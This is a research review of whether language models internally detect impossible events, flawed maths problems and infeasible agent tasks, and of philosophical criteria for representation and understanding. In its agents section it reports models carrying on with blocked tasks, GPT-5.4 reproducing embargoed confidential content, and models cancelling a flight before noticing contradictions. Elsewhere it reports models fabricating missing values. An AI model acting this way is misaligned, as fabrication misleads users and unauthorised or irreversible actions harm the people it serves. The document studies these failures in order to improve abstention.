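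The researcher should also count "yes" and "no" answers separately. Without its impossibility signal, a model should start accepting impossible events and keep accepting possible ones. A general tilt towards "yes", like the tilt towards "False" that Tiwari and colleagues found, could produce the same pattern. If the model also began to agree that Paris is the capital of Spain, a tilt would be the better explanation.

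The model could also get worse at judging whether events are possible but still pick leaves over water for the pillow. The signal would then affect the model's judgments about possibility but not its practical choices.

If performance doesn't drop even though the last probe fails, the model doesn't need the linear signal in those layers for these tasks. It may have the information in a form that no linear probe can find, or work out the answer while writing. Requiring an immediate one-word answer would make the second explanation less likely. The model might also have a signal that it doesn't use, since models sometimes detect that a problem is unsolvable and answer it anyway.

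A patching experiment could then test whether the signal affects more than the model's judgement of what is possible. The researcher would take the part of the freezer sentence's activations that lies along the impossibility directions and copy it into the oven sentence's activations. If the model now denies that someone could bake a cake in an oven, the signal can change its judgement. A follow-up question, such as what the cake looks like after an hour, would test whether related answers change too, as changing one disc in Othello-GPT's internal board changed which moves it treated as legal elsewhere. If the edited model denies that the cake could bake but still describes it as risen and golden, the signal changes the judgement without changing what the model says about heat and batter.

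## How models behave when a problem or task is impossible

Unlike a sentence about a cake in a freezer, a request asks the model to do something. If someone asks for a number and no number fits, a model that uses its information about impossibility should point out the flaw instead of answering. Researchers have tested this with flawed mathematics problems and, more recently, with tasks that a model can't complete using the tools it has. They have repeatedly found models that seem to detect the flaw but answer anyway.

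### Contradictions, missing premises and missing tools

In one problem, Xiros and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B how many licence plates have two different letters followed by two different digits, if the two letters must also be the same. The problem is contradictory because no plate can meet these conditions, but the model multiplied some numbers together, halved the result and answered 1,170.

Other problems lack a premise. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, made such problems by deleting facts from ordinary ones. If James runs 3 sprints 3 times a week and each sprint is 60 metres, he runs 540 metres a week. Without the length of a sprint, the total could be 180 metres, 900 metres or some other distance, so the problem is underdetermined but not impossible.

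Fan and colleagues define a missing-premise problem by counting the answers that follow logically from its premises. With all the premises P, exactly one answer to the question Q follows. With one premise removed, leaving P′, the number is no longer one:

|F(P, Q)| = 1 and |F(P′, Q)| ≠ 1

*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar test and calls every question that fails it under-specified. No answer follows if the sprint length is missing, while in classical logic every answer follows from a contradiction. The test requires exactly one answer, so it puts incomplete and contradictory problems in the same class, although only the contradictory ones describe something impossible.

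A task can be infeasible even if its description makes sense. An agent, meaning a model that acts through tools such as a web browser, can't pay a bill if it has no payment tool. This impossibility depends on the available tools, just as the impossibility of getting from London to New York in under an hour depends on the available aircraft.

The best reply also depends on why the problem or task is impossible. If statements contradict each other, the model should name them. If a task is infeasible, the agent should stop before it does something it can't undo. If a premise is missing, some replies are more helpful than refusing. In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train models with a reward of 1 point for asking for the missing fact, 0.6 for an answer that leaves it as an unknown (such as 9 times the sprint length), and 0.3 for declining to answer, which researchers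 call abstaining. The model loses 0.3 points for answering on a stated assumption and 1 point for silently inventing a value.

Many studies group contradictory and incomplete problems together. Xiros and colleagues include both among their unsolvable problems, so a probe trained on those problems can at best detect that a problem is defective.

### One probe for the problem and one for the reply

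When a model makes up an answer, it may have missed the flaw or detected it without saying so. To tell these apart, Xiros and colleagues trained two linear probes on the same activations. The "knowledge" probe predicts whether the problem is solvable, and the "verbalization" probe predicts whether the model's reply treats it as solvable. Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, labelled the replies and agreed almost perfectly with two human annotators on a sample of 100.

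The table gives each probe's AUC on held-out problems. The last column is the cosine of the angle between the two probes' directions, which is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. "Reasoning" marks models trained to write a long chain of thought before they reply.

| Model | Knowledge probe | Verbalization probe | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.655 | 0.844 | 0.255 |
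| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B (reasoning) | 0.728 | 0.902 | 0.349 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.790 | 0.831 | 0.473 |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking (reasoning) | 0.872 | 0.937 | 0.504 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.824 | 0.850 | 0.647 |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking (reasoning) | 0.851 | 0.929 | 0.609 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.814 | 0.884 | 0.380 |

Xiros and colleagues conclude that models encode the two properties in distinct directions. The directions differ but also overlap. In Llama's 4,096 dimensions, two random directions would almost always have a cosine within 0.05 of zero, so even 0.255 is a substantial overlap.

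Calling what the probe detects "knowledge" assumes too much, since it may be anything that tends to accompany flawed problems, such as the prompt. The researchers used four prompts: an ordinary instruction to solve the problem, one that allowed "unsolvable" as an answer, one that added that the problem was probably unsolvable, and one that also named the two possible flaws. They used the last prompt only with unsolvable problems, and the probes' training data included activations from all four. A probe that detected the last prompt would get some labels right without any information about the mathematics.

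A follow-up by the same researchers, *More Capable, Less Faithful* (Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos, 2026), avoids this problem. It uses only the ordinary prompt and the one that allows "unsolvable", and it pairs each with both kinds of problem. It also includes French and Greek translations of the problems. In all six models tested, a single probe trained on every available language did at least as well as separate probes for each language.

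Xiros and colleagues also found that made-up answers differ from correct abstentions more in the verbalization signal than in the knowledge signal. They infer that fabrication arises mainly when the model expresses its verdict. The difference is partly built into the design, because the verbalization probe was trained to separate these two kinds of reply.

Allowing "unsolvable" as an answer in the prompt changed only the verbalization probe's prediction on 34.6% of unsolvable problems in Gemma, and only the knowledge probe's on 6.6%. Most of the other models showed the same pattern, though in Llama the figures were nearly equal (18.9% and 17.6%). So whatever the knowledge probe detects is fairly stable when the model's reply changes. In the reasoning models, the probe could also detect it from the start of the chain of thought, early enough for it to affect the reply, while the verbalization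 signal grew stronger as the model wrote.

### Steering models towards abstention

To test whether the two directions affect behaviour, Xiros and colleagues steered the models along each of them and along a combination of both. Qwen3 4B then abstained much more often on unsolvable problems, but its abstention rate on solvable problems also rose, from 1% to between 60% and 80% at high steering strengths.

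The researchers then steered only at tokens where the knowledge probe gave "unsolvable" a probability above 0.5. In both Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 30B, this raised abstention on unsolvable problems while keeping it low on solvable ones. The method is a promising way to improve a model's replies, but it is weak evidence that the model uses the signal when nobody intervenes, because the researchers' program reads the probe and decides when to push the model towards abstaining. The unaided model seems to lack this link between detecting that a problem is unsolvable and acting on it.

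The same procedure moved the probes' readings as intended in Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.1 8B, but no strength changed how often the models abstained. Xiros and colleagues conclude that abstention in these two models doesn't depend on the directions. They also describe a 2025 study by Sanyal and colleagues in which steering along a solvability direction didn't change the final answers. However, an edit at one layer can fail for other reasons, such as when the information has already been copied to later tokens.

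They also describe two studies that had positive results with questions about a given text. Slobodkin and colleagues (2023) erased the directions that separated answerable from unanswerable questions, which made the models worse at abstaining. Lavi and colleagues (2026) selected directions by their effect on abstention instead of by probe accuracy, and could then control abstention by adding or removing them. The direction a probe finds may not be the one that influences the output most, so a method that looks for influence directly is more likely to find a signal the model uses.

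### Reasoning models that notice the flaw

Early reasoning models handled problems with missing premises worse than ordinary models did. In Fan and colleagues' 2025 tests on school mathematics problems with a missing premise, DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of 3,246 tokens and abstained on 16.5% of the problems. GPT-4o, which doesn't write a long chain of thought, averaged 202 tokens and abstained on 46.9%. Given only the question "What is the value of a?", R1 wrote thousands of tokens and answered 2. The reasoning models often mentioned the missing premise early on, but they didn't settle on that conclusion and kept guessing what the user had meant.

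Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, studied how five reasoning models respond to unsolvable problems. Their prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" and give a reason if a problem was unsolvable. When the models failed to do this, they either invented the missing information, such as a $9.99 handling charge that wasn't in the problem, or repeated the same reasoning until they reached the limit of 10,000 tokens.

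Liu and colleagues interrupted the models partway and made them answer at once, to find out whether they had recognized the flaw. In more than half of the cases where a model had run out of tokens, it abstained correctly at one of these interruptions. The models could also often explain why the problem was unanswerable, but they were told that it was when they were asked to explain. Asking for the same explanation on solvable problems would have shown how often the models find a flaw that isn't there.

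The researchers also trained linear probes on activations from 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems. The probes' accuracy rose as the reasoning went on and ended above 0.8 in most of the models. Their fix uses these probes to monitor the model's reasoning. When a probe's estimated probability that the problem is unanswerable passes a threshold, the program inserts a strict instruction not to guess and has the model finish early. The table gives the results before and after the fix, in per cent.

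| Model | Abstains on unanswerable problems | Also gives the correct reason | Solves answerable problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 16.9 → 60.9 | 14.4 → 53.2 | 62.0 → 60.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 21.1 → 73.9 | 19.4 → 61.9 | 69.7 → 67.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 37.0 → 74.3 | 33.5 → 62.7 | 70.4 → 68.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 47.2 → 75.3 | 41.9 → 64.4 | 60.9 → 61.6 |
| Qwen3 14B | 54.2 → 78.2 | 48.2 → 69.0 | 66.6 → 65.0 |

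The gain is large, with little loss on answerable problems. However, abstentions without a correct reason rose from 2–6% of replies to unanswerable problems to 8–12% after the fix, so some of the new abstentions probably came from following the inserted instruction. Most of the gain depended on that instruction. In R1-Distill-Llama 8B, finishing early without it raised abstention only to 26.1%.

Gu and colleagues measured detection and abstention separately. Another model read each chain of thought and judged whether the model that wrote it had recognized that information was missing. Their method, Judge-Then-Solve, trains a model to first write a verdict on whether the question is answerable. If the verdict is "unanswerable", the model has to stop reasoning and abstain. The training rewards correct answers, correct abstentions, and replies that match the verdict. For comparison, the researchers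 trained the same models with a plain reward that lacked this structure.

| Model | Training | Detects the gap (%) | Abstains (%) | Correct on well-defined questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | none added | 45.3 | 18.6 | 91.8 |
| | plain reward | 64.7 | 52.7 | 90.3 |
| | Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7 | 88.5 | 86.8 |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | none added | 52.9 | 21.1 | 97.5 |
| | plain reward | 69.4 | 63.6 | 96.1 |
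| | Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9 | 72.4 | 93.4 |

Before training, the R1 model noted the missing information but answered anyway on 26.7% of the questions (45.3 − 18.6), and it never noted the missing information on 54.7%. About two thirds of its failures, and about 60% of Qwen's, were therefore failures to detect the problem, at least in writing. Only a minority of the wrong answers came after the model had noted the problem.

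After Judge-Then-Solve training, both models abstained on more than 99% of the questions where they detected a gap. The method nearly guarantees this, because it rewards the model for acting on its written verdict. Qwen's detection rate was 72.9%, almost the same as the 72.8% the original model reached when simply instructed to check for missing information first. For Qwen, then, the training mostly taught the model to act on gaps it could already detect when prompted. The training also led both models to refuse some questions they could have answered.

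### Agents that carry on with blocked tasks

An agent that misses an obstacle can do more harm than a model that gives a wrong answer, because its actions may be irreversible. For *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) created infeasible tasks by having several strong models complete ordinary ones, then removing the tools that every successful run had used. This produced 1,036 tasks, and human checks confirmed about 95% of a sample.

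Nine models were told to judge whether each task was feasible before starting and to stop if it wasn't. GPT-5.5 did best but still carried on with 23.5% of the infeasible tasks on average, while Qwen3.5 9B carried on with 73.9%. When one model planned and another carried out the plan, the rate fell as low as 2.6%, perhaps because the planner has to list the tools a task requires before the other model uses them. Judge-Then-Solve also has the model judge whether a problem can be solved before trying to solve it.

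Some of these responses may have been wrongly counted as failures. The researchers checked 100 cases where a model had completed a supposedly infeasible task, and in 91 the model had answered without calling any of the required tools. They suspect that the models had memorized answers from public test collections. A model might also have been able to do the task without a tool, since the human checks established only that no remaining tool could replace the missing ones.

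Models seem to handle missing tools more easily than other kinds of obstacles. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, so the model should act in one and stop or ask in the other. A model passes a pair only if it gets both right. Some pairs concern ambiguity or high stakes, where the task is possible but the agent should ask first. The best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, passed 59.5% and 59.4% of the pairs, and the average was 45.7%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since.

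The models passed an average of 67% of pairs when the obstacle was a missing tool but only 33% when it was a contradiction in the instructions. On the contradiction pairs, they handled 90% of the consistent versions correctly but abstained on only 41% of the contradictory ones. They could usually do the work, so their failures came mainly from mishandling the contradiction. Missing tools may have been easier to handle because an agent can quickly check a list of tools, while finding a contradiction requires comparing two statements that are each reasonable alone.

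In some tasks, the obstacle appeared only during the work. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the agent carried on after a tool had returned the relevant evidence. The agent may not have recognized that evidence, but some transcripts are clearer. GPT-5.4 read out a label marking a document as confidential and embargoed, then produced the protected content. Seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

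Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, scored recognition and action separately. In one of their command-line tasks, the agent must recover eleven records when only five ever existed. GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 blocked tasks (84%), but it also avoided fabricating a result, formally abandoned the task and gave the correct reason in only 26 (41%). The difference of 28 tasks includes any cases where the model abandoned the task but gave the wrong reason, so it doesn't measure only failures to act.

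The researchers then searched automatically for better versions of the agent's harness, the prompts and program around the model. On the command-line tasks used in the search, the share that met every criterion rose from 45% to 94%. The gains didn't carry over to new customer-service tasks. With a harness tuned only for abstaining, the agent got 8 of 32 blocked tasks right, the same as before, and completed 9 of 32 feasible tasks, down from 19.

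Another test used a harness that detected the obstacle itself and wrote the abandonment notice on the model's behalf. A scorer that looked only for a notice would have credited the model with 53 of the 64 tasks, although the model had written none of the notices. Steering triggered by a probe raises the same question of whether the model or the surrounding program made the decision.

### Why a model might detect a flaw and not act on it

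When a probe classifies a problem as unsolvable and the model answers anyway, there are at least three possible explanations. The model may not use the signal the probe detects. It may use it, but its training to give answers may outweigh it. Or the probe may be detecting something other than impossibility, such as difficulty or unusual wording.

The failed steering in Gemma and Llama suggests that models don't use the signal the probe detects, and so does Sanyal and colleagues' result. But Gemma must use some information about the flaw. When the prompt allowed "unsolvable" as an answer, Xiros and colleagues' models abstained much more on unsolvable problems and only slightly more on solvable ones. A model can't do this unless its computation distinguishes the two. Gemma probably gets this information from somewhere other than the probe's direction at the layer Xiros and colleagues edited.

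If other influences outweigh the signal, the model behaves as though it had a threshold for abstaining. Suppose its internal score for "this can't be solved" is 0.6 on a flawed problem and 0.1 on a sound one. With a threshold of 0.8, it answers both. If a prompt lowers the threshold to 0.4, it abstains only on the flawed one. Training that rewards only correct answers should raise the threshold, because abstaining is never rewarded.

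Tong and colleagues' experiments fit this explanation best. They trained versions of Qwen3 by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make rewarded replies more likely. When they used only solvable problems and rewarded correct answers, the 8B model's accuracy on school mathematics rose from 83.7% to 93.9%, but its score for handling missing premises fell from 22.8 to 8.7. The 14B model's score fell from 29.2 to 5.3. When they added flawed problems and rewarded asking for clarification, leaving the unknown in the answer or abstaining, the scores reached 51.7 and 57.2. Liu and colleagues' measurements also support this explanation, since the models they tested were less confident in "I don't know" on the problems where the models failed to abstain.

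A threshold also explains what Zoumpoulidi and colleagues saw in versions of Llama adapted to French and Greek. Each version abstained more often in the language it was adapted to, on both solvable and unsolvable problems. It had a lower threshold for refusing in that language, without having better information about the problems.

Tong and colleagues didn't probe the models' activations, so it's unclear whether reinforcement learning weakened the signal or left it intact and raised the threshold for acting on it. Training probes before and after reinforcement learning could help distinguish these explanations, subject to the usual caveats about interpreting probes.

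There are good reasons to suspect that the probes detect something other than impossibility. Researchers made most of the flawed problems by editing sound ones, and edited text can be awkward. The licence-plate problem requires two letters to be different and then requires them to be the same, which a reader might find odd without working out that the count is zero. One probe worked in three languages, so particular English phrases are unlikely to explain the results, but translating an awkward edit doesn't remove the awkwardness.

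The probes also read activations from the model's own reasoning. A model that is stuck writes things like "wait" and "maybe the problem lacks sufficient information". A probe could learn to detect that, which would explain why Liu and colleagues' probes became more accurate as the reasoning went on. Comparing the probes with a classifier trained only on the words of the reasoning would show how much the activations add. There is some evidence that they add something: in R1-Distill-Qwen 7B, using the probe to trigger the intervention led to 73.9% abstention, while checking whether the model's interim answer was "I don't know" led to 41.6%. But the two triggers may have fired at different rates, and a more sensitive trigger would produce more abstentions even with no better information.

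Difficulty is an easier explanation to test. Xiros and colleagues' flawed problems came from the same sources as the solvable ones, so differences in topic or school level can't account for their results. But a flawed problem may still affect the model the way a very hard one does, because its attempts keep failing in both cases. If a probe labelled solvable problems that the model gets wrong as unsolvable, it would be detecting difficulty rather than impossibility.

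Even if the probing results are doubtful, models sometimes detect a problem without acting on it. Gu and colleagues' models wrote that information was missing and then answered anyway, and Chen and colleagues' agent identified obstacles but didn't act on them properly. In these cases, where the detection is in the text, the most plausible explanation is that other influences outweighed the signal. It is less clear that the linear signal in the activations is the same as the recognition the models put into words.

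### Why the reason matters

A model can abstain correctly without understanding anything about the flaw. Of Xiros and colleagues' 1,415 problems, 1,102 are unsolvable, so a model that always refuses would be right 78% of the time. Scoring in pairs prevents this. A model that always refuses fails every pair, and so does one that never refuses. If a model ignores the content and refuses at random with probability r, its chance of passing a pair is:

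r × (1 − r) ≤ 0.25

Paired scoring still rewards a model that refuses whenever the wording looks odd. Asking for the reason makes this strategy much less likely to succeed. Suppose a model that understands the flaws and a model that reacts to odd wording both abstain on 90% of flawed problems, so their abstentions don't distinguish them. Suppose also that each problem has four features that might look like flaws, of which one is real. If the first model names the real flaw 90% of the time and the second guesses it 25% of the time, each correct reason is 0.9 / 0.25 = 3.6 times as likely to come from the first model. Five correct reasons in a row are about 600 times as likely.

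*Soohak* (2026), a collection of research-level mathematics problems, includes questions that were rejected during quality control because of logical flaws or missing assumptions. A refusal counts only if the model engages with the mathematics and indicates that the question has no well-defined answer as written. The flaws arose when people were trying to write sound problems, so the questions are less likely to have the awkwardness of deliberately edited ones.

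A model can give a correct reason by reciting it. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1,170 to the flawed licence-plate problem, but when asked by what number someone should multiply 10 to divide it by 0, it correctly explained that no such number exists because the reciprocal of 0 is undefined. Textbooks give this explanation in nearly the same words, whereas the model would have had to find the contradiction in the licence-plate problem on its own. A correct reason is therefore better evidence of understanding when the flaw is specific to the problem.

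An even better test would check whether the model can use the reason it gives. If it objects that the length of James's sprints is missing, the researcher can supply the length, and the model should answer 540 metres. If the researcher supplies James's age instead, the model should still decline. If it objects that two letters can't be both different and the same, it should be able to say which condition to drop. Without the requirement that the letters match, it should find 26 × 25 × 10 × 9 = 58,500 plates. Paired tasks come close to this test because the sound version is in effect the repaired one, but the model works on the two versions separately and isn't asked what the repair would be.

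## What representation and understanding require

A model seems to understand the flaw in a problem if it can spot the flaw and say how to repair it, and a direction in its activations seems to represent impossibility if it separates possible from impossible events. Whether these descriptions are right depends on what "understand" and "represent" mean. Philosophers have developed standards for both, usually for brains, animals and measuring instruments, and a few have adapted them to language models. Representing something requires less than understanding it, since a map can represent a coastline without understanding anything.

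### Signals that can be wrong

If representing something only meant carrying information about it, as smoke carries information about fire, probes would detect representations directly. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that nothing special would then prevent a language model from representing the world.

But a representation can be wrong, unlike information in this strict sense. If smoke in a forest means fire, then there is a fire, whereas a thought about a dog can occur when only a fox is there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains why this is a problem for the theory that a thought is about whatever causes it. If foxes in poor light cause the same thought as dogs, then on this theory the thought is about "a dog or a fox", and nobody could mistake a fox for a dog. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

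An impossibility direction has the same problem. The vector that Lepori and colleagues built from improbable and impossible sentences also correlates with whether a sentence makes sense and whether it is grammatical. If it gives a high value to a garbled sentence about an ordinary event, we can't tell from the activations alone whether the model has mistaken the sentence for an impossible one or the direction means "impossible or garbled", in which case there is no mistake.

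The philosopher Fred Dretske proposed that what a state represents depends on its function. In Feser's (2010) account of the argument, when a faulty doorbell rings by itself, we still take it to mean that someone has pressed the button, because that is what doorbells are for. People give doorbells their function, but Dretske thought that biology could supply functions too. His example was a marine bacterium with internal magnets. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets point it downwards, away from the oxygen near the surface, which is poisonous to it. If someone moves the bacterium to the southern hemisphere, it swims up towards the oxygen and dies. We could say that its magnets misrepresent where the safe water is, or that they correctly indicate magnetic north, which is now the wrong way to swim.

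Dretske also appealed to functions that a creature acquires by learning. On his account, once training has given a brain state the function of responding to dogs, a later response to a fox is an error. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that a fox would have set off the same state just before the training ended, so the learner may just as well have learned "dog or fox". To rule this out, we seem to need a teacher who meant "dog", and then the theory relies on the meaning of the teacher's thoughts to explain the meaning of the learner's.

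Part of this objection doesn't apply to language models, because their training usually ends at a definite point, after which their weights stay fixed. Training is also a form of selection, and Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, report an argument by Mollo and Millière that it can give internal states the functions that Dretske's approach requires. But pretraining rewards a model for predicting text well, not for detecting impossibility, so a direction's function, if it has one, is whatever contribution to prediction kept it in place. That function might be to mark events that can't happen, or to mark sentences that fiction, jokes or corrections tend to follow. The two usually coincide, but a physics textbook's list of things that can't happen describes impossible events without leading into fiction, jokes or corrections.

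Impossibility poses a further difficulty for theories that explain representation by its causes. Dogs cause thoughts about dogs, but impossible events never happen, so they can't cause anything. The difficulty is smaller for a language model than for a person, because the model receives sentences, and many sentences describe impossible events. It is therefore easier to defend the claim that a model represents a property of its input ("this sentence describes something impossible") than the claim that it represents a limit on what can happen in the world.

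### A job to do

Ramsey (2007), in *Representation Reconsidered*, argues that a state can have the function of responding to something and still not represent it. Scientists often call a brain state a representation because it responds reliably to a stimulus and then influences other states. Ramsey thinks such states are better described as relay circuits, since we could explain the system just as well without calling them representations. The immune system reacts reliably to infections, but nobody says that it represents them. Under what Ramsey calls the job description challenge, anyone who calls a state a representation should explain how it serves as one in the system that contains it.

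In Ramsey's view, elements of an internal model meet the challenge because the system uses them in place of the things they stand for. Othello-GPT's internal board is a good candidate, since the model derives its legal moves from it. An impossibility signal that only raised the probability of the word "no" would be closer to a relay. Removing it would change the answer, so it would pass an intervention test, but it would not meet Ramsey's challenge.

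A similar contrast applies to states that direct behaviour. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, calls a state that only sets off one particular behaviour a trigger. The heart's contractions distribute oxygen around the body, but they aren't instructions to the blood. For Ward, a directive state is a representation only if it can help to bring about an outcome through different behaviours. The directions that Xiros and colleagues used to make Qwen3 4B abstain look like triggers by this test, because we know only that pushing along them produces abstention. A signal that led a model to answer "no" to a question about a freezer, to choose leaves over water for a pillow, and to look for another tool when an agent's task was blocked would be a much stronger candidate for a representation.

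Ward cites several philosophers who think Ramsey's demand dismisses detectors too quickly. Among them is Robert Rupert, who argues that a detector inside a cognitive system can be a genuine mental representation. If they are right, an impossibility direction could count as a representation without doing the kind of job Ramsey requires.

Graded signals must meet a related requirement. The predictions from the modal difference vectors put the sentences about staying awake in the right order, so positions in the activations seem to mirror degrees of possibility. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, holds that this kind of structure is a structural representation only if some operation in the system uses it. Attention heads could do so, since they compute relations between activations, but nobody has shown that any part of a model uses the distance between the activations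 for a possible sentence and an impossible one.

### Harding's criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned ideas like these into tests that researchers can run on a language model. On her proposal, a pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three criteria, which she regards as building blocks for a theory and not as a strict definition:

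- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the model uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activations could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

Harding considers the information criterion met if a probe for the property does well enough on held-out inputs. The modal difference vectors and Lee's impossibility probe both meet this criterion, though they may carry information about a property close to impossibility rather than impossibility itself.

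For use, a researcher has to remove the information and see whether the model's performance gets worse. The difficulty is that nobody knows how the model's later layers read the activations. Harding's solution is to let probes stand in for them. An edit *a* counts as removing the information from the activations *h* only if it makes every successful and plausible probe *g* less certain:

H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

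Here H is entropy. In the toy example, the probe gave the freezer sentence a 0.82 probability of being impossible, which is an entropy of about 0.68 bits. An edit that moves this probability to 0.5 raises the entropy to 1 bit, the maximum for two labels, so it counts as a removal for that probe. An edit that moves it to 0.99 lowers the entropy to 0.08 bits, so it doesn't count. The steering experiment by Lepori and colleagues added a signal, like the second edit, so it can't show use in Harding's sense. The condition has to cover every plausible probe because, as Jiang found, a fresh probe usually recovers what an ablation removed.

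Harding also requires the edit to leave everything else in the activations unchanged. This is manageable for grammar, since an edit could in principle change whether a model treats "man" as singular without affecting how it parses the sentence. Impossibility is harder to isolate because it depends on other facts. Baking a cake in a freezer is impossible because freezers are cold and baking needs heat. If an edit deletes only the model's judgment that this is impossible, later layers may work it out again from those facts. Deleting the facts as well would change much more than the judgment. A null result would therefore be hard to interpret even after a perfect ablation.

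Harding's misrepresentation criterion is meant to explain failures, because researchers often want to know why a model went wrong. She proposes two interventions, *modify* and *correct*. For impossibility, modifying would mean changing the signal on the oven sentence so that it marks the event as impossible, then checking whether the model rejects the event. Correcting would apply when a model accepts an impossible event and its internal signal also marks the event as possible. If repairing the signal repairs the answer, the mistake was a misrepresentation. If the signal was right and the answer was wrong, something else caused the mistake, as may be true of the agents that recognised an obstacle and carried on. Nobody has published either test for an impossibility direction.

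Harding's verdicts are relative to a task, which suits the evidence on impossibility better than a general verdict would. A model could use a signal of impossibility when someone asks whether an event is possible and ignore it while solving a mathematics problem. In Harding's terms, its activations would represent impossibility for the first task but not the second. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that such verdicts are less general and therefore explain less. The objection has some force, because people who say that a model represents impossibility usually don't mean that it does so only when asked. The paper also rejects the misrepresentation criterion, arguing that representing or misrepresenting something doesn't by itself explain what a system does.

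### Standards for belief-like states

A belief is a more demanding kind of representation. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards, each a matter of degree, for judging whether a model's internal tag for "true" or "false" counts as a belief. A tag for "this can't happen" would be the same sort of belief, so the standards apply to it too.

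| Standard | What an impossibility direction would need | Where the evidence stands |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct verdicts where the model should know the answer | Largely met in models of two billion parameters or more, on a few small collections |
| Coherence | The same verdict for rewordings, and verdicts that fit together logically | Largely untested |
| Uniformity | One direction that works across subjects | Partly met: transfer from physics to biology. Smaller models fail even across two kinds of inconceivable event |
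| Use | A role in the model's answers that suits a belief | Untested, apart from preliminary steering |

Accuracy is the easiest standard to meet and the easiest to misread. Researchers have to test it on settled questions, just as someone learning an unknown language starts with sentences like "it is raining". But many properties coincide with truth on settled questions, such as being easy to check online. Herrmann and Levinstein's tests of truth probes showed the same problem with negation that Vicidomini later found. A probe for impossibility might detect only that people often say an event can't happen. Testing it on events whose impossibility is too obvious for anyone to mention, such as a spoon swallowing a lake, would help to separate impossibility from what people say about it.

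Coherence has an unusual form here, because possibility has its own logic. If two things can happen together, each can happen separately, but the reverse doesn't hold. Writing ◇ for "it could happen that":

◇(A and B) implies ◇A and ◇B, but ◇A and ◇B together do not imply ◇(A and B)

An oven could stay cold all day, or Anna could bake a cake in it that day, but both could not happen. A direction that adds up the oddness of the separate parts would not score the combination as impossible. Negation is another test. "Nobody baked a cake inside a freezer" is true and describes nothing impossible, although it contains the same unusual combination of words as the original sentence. Lepori and colleagues tested isolated sentences about single events, so we don't know how their vectors would do on combined events or negated sentences.

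Uniformity is partly a practical standard. Herrmann and Levinstein want to read a model's beliefs in areas where nobody knows the answer, which works only if one method of reading holds across subjects. They accept that a model could track the truth with different signals for different subjects, and would then have beliefs in some sense but no single belief-like representation. Similarly, a model might have one signal for physical violations involving heat and weight, another for misused verbs and a third for contradictions. This possibility is also why Lee would want a signal to carry over to new systems of rules before calling it a concept.

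The use standard overlaps with Harding's, but it is harder to test. If an edit makes a model treat "people" as singular, the model should predict "is" where it used to predict "are". But the effect of a belief depends on the system's other goals, since a liar and an honest person act differently on the same belief. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, an edit weakens a model's acceptance of a sentence saying that umbrellas keep people dry. If the model then recommends a newspaper to someone about to walk in the rain, the signal was guiding its advice.

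### Why the cake won't bake

A model that met all of these standards would have something like the belief that nobody can bake a cake in a freezer. Many people hold such beliefs without understanding them. For example, a passenger can be sure that an aeroplane can't fly to the Moon and not know why.

Several philosophers tie understanding to knowing the reason something is so and being able to use that reason. In Alison Hills's account, someone who understands why something is so can follow an explanation of it, give one in their own words, draw the conclusion from the reason, and do the same for similar but not identical cases. Stephen Grimm describes understanding as seeing how the parts of a situation depend on one another, so that one can anticipate how changing one part would affect the others. Beckmann and Queloz find broad agreement among such accounts that understanding means grasping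 connections, which they distinguish from collecting facts.

Paulina Sliwa defends a competing view, that understanding why something is so is just knowing why it is so. The two views differ over reasons learned by hearsay. A child whose father tells her that a cake won't bake in the freezer because the freezer is too cold knows why it won't bake. If she can't tell whether it would bake in the refrigerator, Hills would say that she doesn't yet understand. A language model's training text contains an enormous number of explanations, so the model can easily be in the child's position. Hills's account therefore gives the more useful test.

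In the cake example, understanding would include three abilities. One is naming what rules the event out. Batter sets when heat changes its starch and egg proteins, and a freezer takes heat away. "Freezers aren't meant for baking" is true but isn't the reason. Another is seeing what would make the event possible, and the last is working out what else would then be different. Small changes to the story test whether someone has the right reason:

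| Change | Could the cake bake inside? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The freezer is new and bright red | No | Colour and age make no difference to the heat |
| Someone unplugs the freezer and it warms to room temperature | No | Batter needs far more heat than a kitchen supplies |
| A fault heats the freezer to 180 °C | Yes | It now does what an oven does |
| A fault keeps an oven at −18 °C | No | The appliance's name doesn't supply heat |

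Someone who judges by which words go together will get the last two rows wrong, because "cake" goes with "oven" whatever the temperature. Someone who has learned only that cold stops cakes from baking may get the second row wrong, where the cold is gone but the cake still doesn't bake. Getting all four rows right requires knowing the actual reason a cake doesn't bake, which is too little heat.

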